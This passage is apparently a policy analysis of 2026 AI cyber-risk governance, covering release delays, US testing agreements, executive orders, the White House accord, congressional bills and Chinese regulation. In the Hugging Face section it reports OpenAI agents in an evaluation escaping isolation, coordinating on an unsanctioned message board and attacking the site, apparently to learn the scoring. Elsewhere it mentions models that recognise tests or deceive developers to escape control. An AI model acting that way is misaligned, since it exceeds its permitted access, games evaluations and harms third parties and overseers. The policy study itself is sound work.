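If governments had set a threshold at the level of Mythos 5, Kimi would have exceeded it. Under the London proposal, the tests would have come before the release of the weights, which Moonshot might have had to delay. AISI published its results on 8 December, about five weeks after the promised release date, when nobody could withdraw the weights.

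### Whether delay protects defenders or concentrates access

The argument for delay is that it gives defenders time to find and repair flaws. According to the first update on Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May. A small group of defenders can protect a very large number of people, because when the maintainers of an operating system repair a flaw, every user who installs the update benefits, including those who never had access to the model.

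In the same update, Anthropic reported that progress was now limited mainly by how fast people could confirm, disclose and repair flaws, rather than how fast they could find them. The Glasswing announcement came about 30 weeks before the date Moonshot promised for its weights. To repair 10,000 flaws in that time, maintainers would have had to fix more than 330 every week. A longer delay does little good if repairs are not keeping up, so public money for maintainers may help as much as early access to a model.

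Publishing a fix also creates a danger, because attackers can study it to find the flaw and then target anyone who has not yet installed it. Moonshot's test measured almost exactly this skill, the ability to exploit recently disclosed flaws. Large technology companies update quickly, but hospitals and water companies, the targets that most worried the London signatories, often run old equipment that they cannot easily take offline.

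Critics of restricted access can point to who received it. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the American think tank IAPS, says the launch limited the model to "a few major technology companies". That leaves out the 40 or so other organisations, but all eleven launch partners were American, and several compete in security products with firms that did not get the model. Anthropic also presented its lead as a strategic asset, writing that the United States and its allies must stay decisively ahead in AI. The London statement instead asks the United States and China to treat these attacks as a common threat, since a Chinese hospital runs much of the same software as an American one.

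Other governments had to ask for information. Anthropic agreed to brief members of the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial regulators, at the request of the governor of the Bank of England (CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026)). Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that middle powers have become anxious about their cybersecurity and argues that they would do better to act together. The American order in June, which cut off all foreign users, showed that these countries could suddenly lose access.

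Moonshot, by contrast, argues that open weights let many more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that receive little attention. A company can also run an open model on its own machines, without sending confidential code to a foreign supplier. These are real advantages, but attackers get the model on the same day and need to find only one flaw the defenders missed.

A short delay seems to do more good than harm as long as access keeps widening and someone other than the developer decides who counts as a defender. Anthropic has done reasonably well at widening access. Since 6 October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access to its most capable models. The London signatories wrote that governments should support developers in giving early access, but did not say who would decide who counts as a defender.

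No single company can make the delay last long. AISI estimated in July that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the closed ones on hacking tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025, and its December results suggest that the gap has held. A compact that covered only American developers would give defenders at most those four to seven months.

### The one-year forecast so far

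The London forecast covers the year to April 2027. Other official bodies soon issued similar warnings. In May the Bank of England, Britain's financial regulator and the Treasury said that frontier models could already hack better than a skilled practitioner, faster and at lower cost. In June intelligence agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand wrote that the "timeline is not years, it is months", according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* (2026). The test results are better evidence than these warnings that the scientists were right.

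At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on CyScenarioBench, a test of carrying out complete cyberattacks, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. By June, Mythos 5 had scored 36.7 per cent. Open models followed quickly. In a joint British and American evaluation published by NIST, the American standards agency, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. A few months later, its successor matched Mythos 5 on AISI's new cyber ranges.

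"Minimal capacity" is also nearly accurate. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and K3.1 Pro builds on it. If each parameter takes four bits, the model needs about 1.4 terabytes of memory, or 18 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, an attacker could rent those for $36 an hour. A small criminal group could easily afford that, though someone in it would need to know how to set up the model.

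It is less clear whether these abilities are "state-level". AISI's networks had no people defending them, and the institute cautions that its results do not necessarily mean a model could break into a well-defended network. The signatories did not say which abilities they meant by "certain", so they could claim success on fairly weak evidence. Under a stricter reading, an open model would have to get through AISI's hardest range, as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra already has. Astra came out in early September, so if the open models stay four to seven months behind, one would match it between January and early April 2027, just inside the year.

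The signatories also expected "significant damage", but there is less evidence of that so far. In early December the American Bar Association blamed "AI-powered malicious activity" for keeping its website down for ten days, but the site is not critical infrastructure. The year's best-known AI intrusion, the break-in at Hugging Face, had no malicious user behind it. It happened during testing, at a stage before any of the London proposals on release or access would have applied.

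## The United States government's response in 2026

The London scientists asked for cyber thresholds with legal force. Over the rest of 2026, the American government set up much of what they had described, including a threshold, tests before release and early access for defenders, but it let developers decline to take part. In June it also showed that it could make a company withdraw a model. By December, members of Congress had proposed three bills to replace this mix of voluntary measures and government discretion with law.

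### The May testing agreements

On 5 May the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that tests AI models, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The office began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, so it now had access to models from five developers, not including Meta. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, this was a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first to beat China. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, had only just taken over from a former Anthropic employee who was reportedly pushed out after four days.

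Under the agreements, CAISI can test models before and after release. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on still-unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give it versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Testing whether a model exceeds a capability threshold requires this access, because a tester who sees only the version with full safeguards may measure the safeguards instead of the model's capabilities. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some testing can happen in classified facilities.

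The announcement gave the number of evaluations but none of the results, and it described any improvements companies made to their products as voluntary. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, similarly criticizes the 2024 agreements because they did not provide for public transparency or include every frontier developer.

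### The June order and its secret threshold

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. He had pulled an earlier version amid concerns that it could hurt American competitiveness, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The signed order asks developers for access up to 30 days before release, whereas the original draft asked for up to 90 days, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Politico.

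The order concerns "covered frontier models", which are models with advanced hacking abilities. Its official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up a process that works roughly as follows:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is still building is covered.
2. Officials assess the model's cyber abilities with classified benchmarks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence agency, consults other officials and decides whether the model is over the threshold.
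3. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organisations such as operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences.

The order counts the 30-day window back from the date on which trusted partners get the model, although Morrison Foerster summarises it as 30 days before deployment. If the developer of a hypothetical model, Heron, planned to give it to a group of banks and power companies on 1 October, government access could start on 1 September. The order sets no minimum interval between the partners' access and public release, although the London scientists wanted a delay so that defenders could find and repair flaws. The developer could therefore offer Heron to everyone on 2 October, leaving the defenders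 one day for that work.

Every step is voluntary for the developer, and the order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise any mandatory licence or advance clearance for developing or releasing a model. The order's compulsory parts apply to government agencies. For instance, the Treasury had 30 days to form a clearinghouse where companies and agencies would coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them and decide which to repair first. This may be the most useful part of the order, because repairs had been the bottleneck for Anthropic and its partners in May. But the order provided no new money, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested any for the clearinghouse in the coming year's budget.

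The 2023 order made reporting compulsory but used training computation as a stand-in for capability. The new order sets a threshold based on capability itself, as the IDAIS scientists had wanted since Ditchley, but does not make reporting compulsory. It also covers only hacking, so it has no equivalent of London's tiers for biology. A model that could guide someone through making a virus but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

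Keeping the benchmarks classified prevents developers from training models on the questions, and publishing a test of hacking skill might give attackers ideas. But secrecy doesn't stop a model from recognising that it is being tested. It also prevents outside scientists from checking whether the threshold is sensible, or whether the NSA director applies it evenly to different companies. The order lets officials decide when it is "appropriate" to share assessments with developers and researchers.

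The choice of the NSA is also awkward because the agency breaks into foreign computers as well as protecting American ones. Three days after the order, a presidential memorandum told the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. The government was therefore asking to examine models it also planned to use, and other countries may reasonably wonder which purpose takes priority.

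### The order to withdraw Claude Fable

Ten days after the assurance that there would be no licensing, the government issued an export-control directive ordering Anthropic to bar foreign nationals. The company withdrew Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in response on 12 June, three days after releasing them.

American export law can treat giving a foreigner access to a controlled technology as an export, even if that person is in the United States. A company that serves the public online can't easily verify every user's nationality, which presumably explains why Anthropic withdrew the models from Americans too. The directive most likely came from the Commerce Department, which administers most export controls on civilian technology, but the Congressional Research Service does not name the department responsible. It lists the directive among the administration's "other approaches" and suggests that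 Congress consider how the episode will affect companies' willingness to comply.

The bar on foreigners no longer applied in its original form by December, when a British government institute was testing Mythos 5. Its effect on other developers may have lasted longer. A company that had read the June order could think it was free to release a model without asking anyone. After 12 June, it knew that the government might intervene after a release, under a different law and with no published threshold. That gives developers a strong reason to join a voluntary review, which makes joining less of a free choice.

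### The Hugging Face break-in and the first bills

In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack, apparently mostly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

Duball writes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the hack "ignited the latest safety push". That is right about Congress and the White House meeting in September, but the administration had begun to turn towards testing in May, after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The hack added a different worry, that models could do damage before their release, as the agents at OpenAI did. The June order deals with what happens when a developer shares a dangerous model.

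On 23 July, members of the House introduced a bill in response to the hack. It would authorise the government to shut down or restrict risky models, according to Baeza Garcia (2026) in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. The Department of Homeland Security would order shutdowns only in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The bill resembles the Ditchley demand for immediate termination and would be just as hard to apply to open-weight models.

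The FRONTIER Act, from the same week, was broader. It grew out of a draft that the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan had published in June. That draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), which also quotes a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about advanced AI. The draft applied only to developers with revenue above $50 million, and its definition of a safety incident left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape control, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Such deception was among the behaviours that most worried the Shanghai scientists.

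The July version placed heavier duties on larger developers. They would publish information about their models, keep a risk-management framework, hire independent auditors and report incidents, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. Its definition of catastrophic risk, in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), uses the same figures for casualties and damage as California's law. The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* picks out three further changes:

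- Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident, where the June draft gave them 15 days. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident would not require any harm to have occurred.
- The government would keep a public register of large frontier developers, who would have to disclose their ultimate owners.
- The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether AI auditors were still independent of the companies they examine.

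The register was the closest federal legislation had come to the first Ditchley recommendation, but it would list companies, whereas the scientists wanted governments to know about individual models. An official could use it to find out who owned a developer, but not whether that developer was training an unusually capable model.

Other members of Congress focused on automated AI research. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act was a response to that statement. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, it would have CAISI track how far AI systems can research and develop their own successors. The bill would not give the government power to act on that information.

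Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

### The unpublished August framework

On 4 August, the White House met with large developers to settle the voluntary framework that the June order had called for. The participants, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, agreed to the framework, but the administration then decided not to publish it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that even the thresholds and the list of included models are secret, and that smaller AI labs are unhappy.

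A large developer that helped settle the terms knows which abilities will bring its next model under review and can plan the release around a month of government access. A start-up that had no part in settling them has to ask officials about each model, without knowing what they are looking for or how its rivals fared. After what happened to Anthropic in June, it also can't safely ignore the framework. Critics of the scientists' proposal for registration had warned that oversight would favour the biggest companies, and this arrangement may do so more than a published rule would.

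The arguments for classifying the benchmarks give little reason to keep the review procedures secret. Officials could withhold the test questions and still publish who is eligible for review, how long it takes and what a company can do if it disagrees with the result. The European rules show that this is possible, since anyone can read when a provider has to notify the Commission and how it can contest its model's classification.

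### The White House accord of 29 September

By September the argument was mainly about whether the government or the companies should set the standards. Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Two days after that report, a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to the Senate's leaders asking for binding government standards, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). FAR.AI, which had organised the first IDAIS meeting, signed the letter.

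On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six companies he had chosen signed an accord called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI. Microsoft had signed a testing agreement in May but did not sign the accord. The accord set no dates for its four steps. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed on some dates with the administration's AI task force, which the Director of National Intelligence chairs.

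| What each company promised | Dates agreed in December |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment | A plan by 31 December, minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Staff with enough authority to keep models from hacking other systems | A safety team by 31 December |
| An independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work | Hired by 31 December, with no date for finishing an audit |
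| A board committee to review the auditors' reports | The company will "aim" to hold a meeting by 31 January |

Companies face no penalty for breaking these promises. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that the companies would be "policing each other", since their own businesses would suffer if something went wrong. According to the accord's text, "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws" (quoted in Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta described the accord as a start. The Associated Press article also reports that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to.

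The accord lacks an important part of the Seoul commitments, in which each company promised to define a level of risk at which it would stop. None of the accord's four steps sets such a level or requires a company to choose one, so an auditor could find that every control worked as designed and still have no basis for objecting to the release of a dangerous model. The companies also hire their own auditors, and the accord has no equivalent of the accreditation body that Brundage and colleagues proposed to keep auditors honest.

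The arrangement has two strengths. Six of the industry's most important companies have publicly promised independent audits, which the scientists had demanded since the Ditchley meeting, and have set a date for them. The board committees may also matter, because directors who have received a critical report will find it hard to claim later that they did not know about the problems.

On the day of the signing, opponents in Congress blocked a bill that would have made government review mandatory. House Speaker Mike Johnson, who stood beside the President, described the accord to reporters as a set of voluntary commitments that "sets forth expectations" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). He also said changes in the technology had made the House's earlier report on AI legislation obsolete, according to Duball.

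In October the administration decided to let Britain's AI Security Institute resume early testing of American models. This modest step partly makes up for the secrecy of evaluations in the United States. The institute published its findings on Claude Mythos Preview in the spring, and outsiders learn more from one such report than from a count of confidential evaluations.

### Three bills in Congress

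Anthropic had meanwhile been circulating its own draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and said it would arguably make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it already was. A law may not be an improvement on a voluntary scheme, because if Congress passes a weak one, companies can point to it when officials ask for more.

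The bills that followed took the opposite approach. Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act, this time without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. On 19 November, three House members announced the SAFE AI Act (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills, and the table follows its account except where it refers to the July text.

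| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An advanced model; in the July text, duties grew with the developer's size | The planned release of an advanced model | The planned use of a frontier model, inside the company or outside it |
| Regulator | A new one in the Commerce Department | A new one in the Commerce Department | A new one in the Commerce Department |
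| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
| Binding federal safety standards | No | Approval required for each release | Yes |
| Power to block | Yes, for dangerous models | Yes, by refusing approval | Yes, by decision of the Commerce Secretary |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

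All three would give the government the power it lacks under the accord, and they differ mainly in who has to act first. Under the MONITOR Act, a model stays off the market until the regulator approves it, so delays hurt the developer. The Ditchley scientists came close to demanding this kind of licensing system. Under the FRONTIER Act, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, the regulator could block a dangerous model but would have no binding standard for judging it. It would have to justify each decision from scratch, probably in court, while the developer waited to sell the model.

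The SAFE AI Act would apply earliest, requiring tests before a company uses a model internally. That fits the events of 2026 better than a rule about release. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were being evaluated at the time, and a compulsory evaluation could go wrong in the same way if its evaluators did not contain the model properly. Evaluators inside the company might at least notice sooner. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which would give developers a financial reason to contain their tests.

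Its boldest provision would let CAISI limit how fast the capabilities of companies' models grow, or what goes into developing them. For example, CAISI could cap the computation a company uses for new models or require a specified amount of human involvement in research. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. No earlier American proposal comes as close to the first Beijing red line, under which no system should improve itself without human approval and help.

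The main practical weakness of the SAFE AI Act is that most of its measures would take 18 months to start, although the Commerce Secretary could order an emergency halt almost at once. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, the delayed measures would apply from July 2028, by which time developers may have replaced their leading models several times. In early December, the bill had one Republican sponsor and the other two bills had none. Any of the three that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January will have to start again in the next Congress.

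### Whether testing should stay voluntary

Speed is the best argument for the administration's approach. CAISI carried out its 40 evaluations without waiting for a law, and the framework was ready about two months after the President asked for it. Agreements are also easy to change, while a cyber benchmark written into law in 2026 might soon measure something every model can do. Speed is a reason to start with agreements, but it does not show that they should remain the only safeguard once Congress has had time to act.

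Supporters also say that cooperation gets the government better access. A developer that trusts its testers may hand over a model without safeguards and explain its weaknesses, while one facing a possible ban has reason to share as little as possible. This argument has some merit, but the Congressional Research Service sees risks even in voluntary testing. Companies that take part may face probing questions about how they design and train their models, and hackers could target the sensitive details that agencies collect.

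The third argument is competition with China. "We can't stifle it, and we're leading by a lot," Trump said of AI on the day of the accord. How much a review would hurt depends on the size of that lead. The British estimate put the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, four to seven months behind on hacking tasks. If a 30-day review delayed a release by its full length, it would use up between a seventh and a quarter of that lead. The 90 days in the earlier draft would have used up three sevenths to three quarters, so the President had some reason to shorten the window. The same figures suggest that the lead can survive a month's review, voluntary or not, especially if the developer runs its own tests during that time.

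The Congressional Research Service lists three ways a voluntary scheme could leave gaps: a major developer might decline to take part, officials might define covered models too narrowly, or the review might be too short to find problems. The first is the most serious, because a company with something to hide is the most likely to refuse. But the government can put pressure on developers, as it showed in June. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's licensing system would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. If they are right, the United States already has a form of licensing without published criteria or a right of appeal, and developers might be better off with a law.

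The record of self-policing in 2026 is mixed. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the accord, though no law required it to. But Duball also cites a New York Times report that the company ignored employees' security warnings months before the break-in at Hugging Face, and that executives had pressed for faster testing. The accord relies primarily on internal controls and on staff with the authority to use them, and these seem to have failed in this case. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the consequences of such incidents will grow as models improve.

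The accord sets no penalties, so for now they may have to come from the courts. OpenAI faces a class action in California over the break-in. The plaintiffs rely on the state's computer crime law and argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence. Anthropic has told prospective investors that it may face "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

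## China's response from 2023 to 2026

China has required companies to register public chatbots since August 2023, two months before the scientists met at Ditchley Park. In 2026, American officials were still asking developers to volunteer their models for testing. But Chinese officials wrote their registration rule mainly to control what chatbots tell the public, so whether a developer has to register does not depend on its model's skill at hacking or biology.

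### What the registration rules cover

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services apply to companies that offer AI-generated text, images or other content to the public in mainland China. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, the company must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice this works much like a licence, because the regulator can keep a chatbot off the market until it is satisfied.

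The assessments focus mainly on politically sensitive content, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). Under a technical standard from February 2024, testers draw at least 1,000 questions from a larger bank, and at least 90 per cent of the model's answers must be acceptable. Most of the risks the standard lists concern the answers themselves, such as content that undermines the state or discriminates against a group.

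If a Chinese company trained Heron, the hypothetical model that can break into networks, it would not have to register the model while using it only in its own laboratory, because the measures exempt technology that is not offered to the public. Once the public could use Heron, it would need registration, as would a far weaker chatbot, but it could pass the assessment without anyone having measured how well it hacks.

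Even so, China already has much of what the Ditchley signatories wanted: a compulsory register, tests before launch and a regulator that can refuse approval. Adding tests for dangerous capabilities to that review would probably be easier than creating a review from scratch, as the three American bills would have to. The obstacle is more likely to be economic. Singer and colleagues note that the final measures were less restrictive than the draft and called for equal emphasis on development and safety, at a time when the leadership wanted growth after the pandemic lockdowns.

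### Whether any rule depends on frontier capability

Official guidance covers frontier risks more fully than the binding rules do. In September 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework, which listed both help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and a future loss of human control as dangers. A second version, published a year later, proposes grading risks by where a system is used, how widely it is used and how intelligent it is. Grading by intelligence is the closest Chinese national guidance has come to a capability threshold, but the framework is not binding and does not set a level of intelligence at which a developer's duties would change.

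In the summer of 2026 Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group wrote that China "imposes modest requirements on foundation models", the general-purpose models behind chatbots and other products. Regulators concentrated on applications instead. Her comments appeared in the *Forum* of DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy. On that evidence, no Chinese rule imposes duties based on whether a model has frontier capabilities. This could change quickly, since another contributor, Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China, expected more capability testing before release and stricter limits on what companies may release.

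### The China AI Safety and Development Association

In February 2025, on the sidelines of the Paris summit, Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). They described it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States. It is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

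Several members test models, but the association itself does not. Singer and colleagues found no sign that it had its own staff or budget, whereas the British institute started with £50 million a year and over 100 people. They concluded that the association's main job was to represent China abroad and advise the government. Its website was only in English. Its English name puts safety before development, the reverse of the order in its Chinese name.

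The association's relationship to the state was unclear at first. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister who had signed the Beijing red lines, wrote that it had government support. According to Concordia AI, an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning body, publicly confirmed this in July 2025.

### The World AI Conferences of 2025 and 2026

That official was speaking at the World AI Conference, which China holds in Shanghai every July. Singer and colleagues had suggested the 2025 conference as an early test of the association's influence, based on how seriously top leaders engaged with frontier safety and whether concrete commitments followed.

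The results were mixed. Premier Li Qiang, China's second-ranking leader, called for AI to remain under human control, but the published summary of his speech added little to what he had said the year before. The association did host the conference's first plenary session on safety, where the head of the state-affiliated China Academy of Information and Communications Technology warned that AI could be misused for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

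The concrete commitments were weaker. The association released an updated set of voluntary promises, which 22 Chinese companies had signed. They now promised to prevent risks in "frontier fields" but did not define those risks, and Concordia AI found the published examples of company practice rather generic. The conference's Global AI Governance Action Plan included shared platforms for safety tests that different countries would recognise, which would be useful for any international threshold, but it named no government body to carry this out.

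On 17 July 2026 Xi Jinping gave the keynote speech, his first appearance in person at the conference. He said that, with AI advancing so fast, "we must […] constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", as quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). He also called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems to keep AI under human control.

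Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, writes in the DigiChina collection that this was Xi's first known mention of loss of control specifically about AI. She doubts he meant the term as safety researchers do. In Chinese policy, "control" can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. An essay in the Communist Party's main theory journal, published the day before the speech, used a broad idea of human control that included preserving people's judgement and power in an age of AI. A leader who thinks of control this way might worry more about citizens relying on chatbots than about a model copying itself to another computer.

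Xi also distinguished "inherent and secondary risks". Arcesati thinks this could indicate concern about flaws in the models themselves, and Lu considers the prominence Xi gave these risks a "subtle but meaningful posture shift". But the 2025 governance framework had already used the same Chinese terms as categories of risk. Xi may have been using established vocabulary, which would make the phrase weak evidence of a new concern.

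The *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference*, reproduced by Jiemian (2026), recommends that governments "explore tiered and category-based management" of AI risks. It also asks leading AI companies to develop their models prudently, give them guardrails and deploy frontier models safely, because these models could threaten finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport.

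Tiered management sounds like the framework that the Venice scientists proposed, but the statement does not specify what would determine a model's tier. It could be the model's abilities, its number of users or the industry that uses it. If it were the industry, a hospital's scheduling software might be in a high tier and a dangerous hacking model in a low one. The word "explore" also does not commit anyone to a timetable, and a conference chair cannot impose duties on a company.

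### Talks between the United States and China

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for their governments' first talks on AI, but announced no agreement. That November, Presidents Xi and Biden agreed that AI should not be given control of nuclear weapons. This was effectively a red line for the two countries' armed forces, but it did not limit what companies may build.

The next big step came in September 2026, when Xi visited Washington. The two governments set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with its next round due in November, and agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two official texts side by side. They match closely, except that the White House uses "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. The title of its "Super Intelligence Dialogue"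 is therefore not evidence that the talks are about hypothetical systems far beyond human ability.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This part of the talks comes closest to the coordination the London scientists requested. Exchanging methods does not oblige either country to test anything, but if both governments used similar tests, they could later agree on a result that should delay a release.

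The incident channel resembles a small part of the Venice proposal for emergency preparedness. As of mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). They also need to agree on what counts as an incident, as the break-in at Hugging Face illustrates. American agents attacked an American platform, so Washington could have called it a domestic matter, but Chinese developers also share their models there. A government might also hesitate to warn a rival about an accident that reveals what its best unreleased model can do.

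Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also described the agreement as meaning that no "major military operation" should begin without a human, which would allow a drone to choose its own target once a person had started the operation. Without a published text, it is unclear which version the presidents accepted.

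Xi and Trump were further apart on civilian AI. Xi asked for coordination on safety, while Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they had agreed on "minimum guardrails", but this is unconfirmed. Three days before the meeting, the American government had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The presidents were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

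These agreements cover what armies may do and what governments tell each other after something goes wrong, but none of them contains a capability threshold for civilian models.

### Whether the scientists influenced Beijing

Several Chinese participants in the dialogues had the kind of government access that made influence possible in the Pugwash case. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who signed several of the statements, is an important outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. Yi Zeng sits on a national committee that helps shape AI policy. Andrew Yao received a public letter from Xi praising his scientific work. Singer and colleagues explain that academics are one of the main channels for policy ideas to reach Chinese leaders, so these connections matter more than they would in a country where lobbyists and think tanks compete for the same role.

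Foreign participants also met officials. Around the Shanghai dialogue in July 2025, Geoffrey Hinton met a vice minister of science and Chen Jining, the party secretary of Shanghai and a member of the 24-person Politburo. Yao attended the meeting with Chen. Hinton was warning publicly that week about losing control of AI, and Concordia AI thinks he probably raised the subject in private. The official accounts do not show which risks they discussed or whether anyone changed their mind.

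The dialogues left their clearest trace in the wording of a document that CnAISDA presented at its launch. The Beijing signatories had wanted governments to have "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models". Eleven months later, the association asked for the ability "to curb the proliferation and operation of dangerous models". The Chinese version is even closer, referring to the means of curbing their "distribution and operation". The document also calls for scientific consensus on red lines and for "early warning thresholds", the term used in Venice.

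So many matches are unlikely to be a coincidence. But the same people were involved in both efforts, and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which co-hosted the association's launch, later co-hosted the fourth dialogue. The wording therefore shows that participants brought their ideas into a state-supported body, but not that ministers accepted them. The English version includes early warning *thresholds*, while the Chinese version mentions only "early warning" about systems that may pose catastrophic risks, so a Chinese official who read it would not have encountered the idea of a capability level.

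The leadership's own statements are harder to trace to the scientists, and officials could have written them without reading an IDAIS statement. In July 2024, four months after the Beijing dialogue, the party's Central Committee adopted the goal of a supervision system for AI safety. In April 2025 the Politburo held a study session on AI and called for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, much as Xi did in 2026. The timing is consistent with influence from the scientists, but the 2024 decision listed AI alongside pandemics and cybersecurity, and the official explanation referred to jobs, privacy and international norms. The Chinese word used for safety also means security.

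China had expressed some of the ideas before the dialogues, so the dialogues can't have caused those statements. In 2021, a body chaired by Xue published ethical norms from China's science ministry that called for AI to remain under human control. In July 2023, three months before Ditchley, China's ambassador to the United Nations told the Security Council that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which supported an international institution for AI, also came out before the Ditchley statement.

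Other events may explain China's later response. Chinese experts signed a statement on extinction risk in May 2023, their government took part in the Bletchley summit, and new safety institutes in London and Washington gave China examples to copy. Lu offers the simpler explanation that Chinese leaders treated the safety of foundation models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged behind, and took it more seriously as those models approached the frontier. On this account, officials would have become more concerned even without the scientists.

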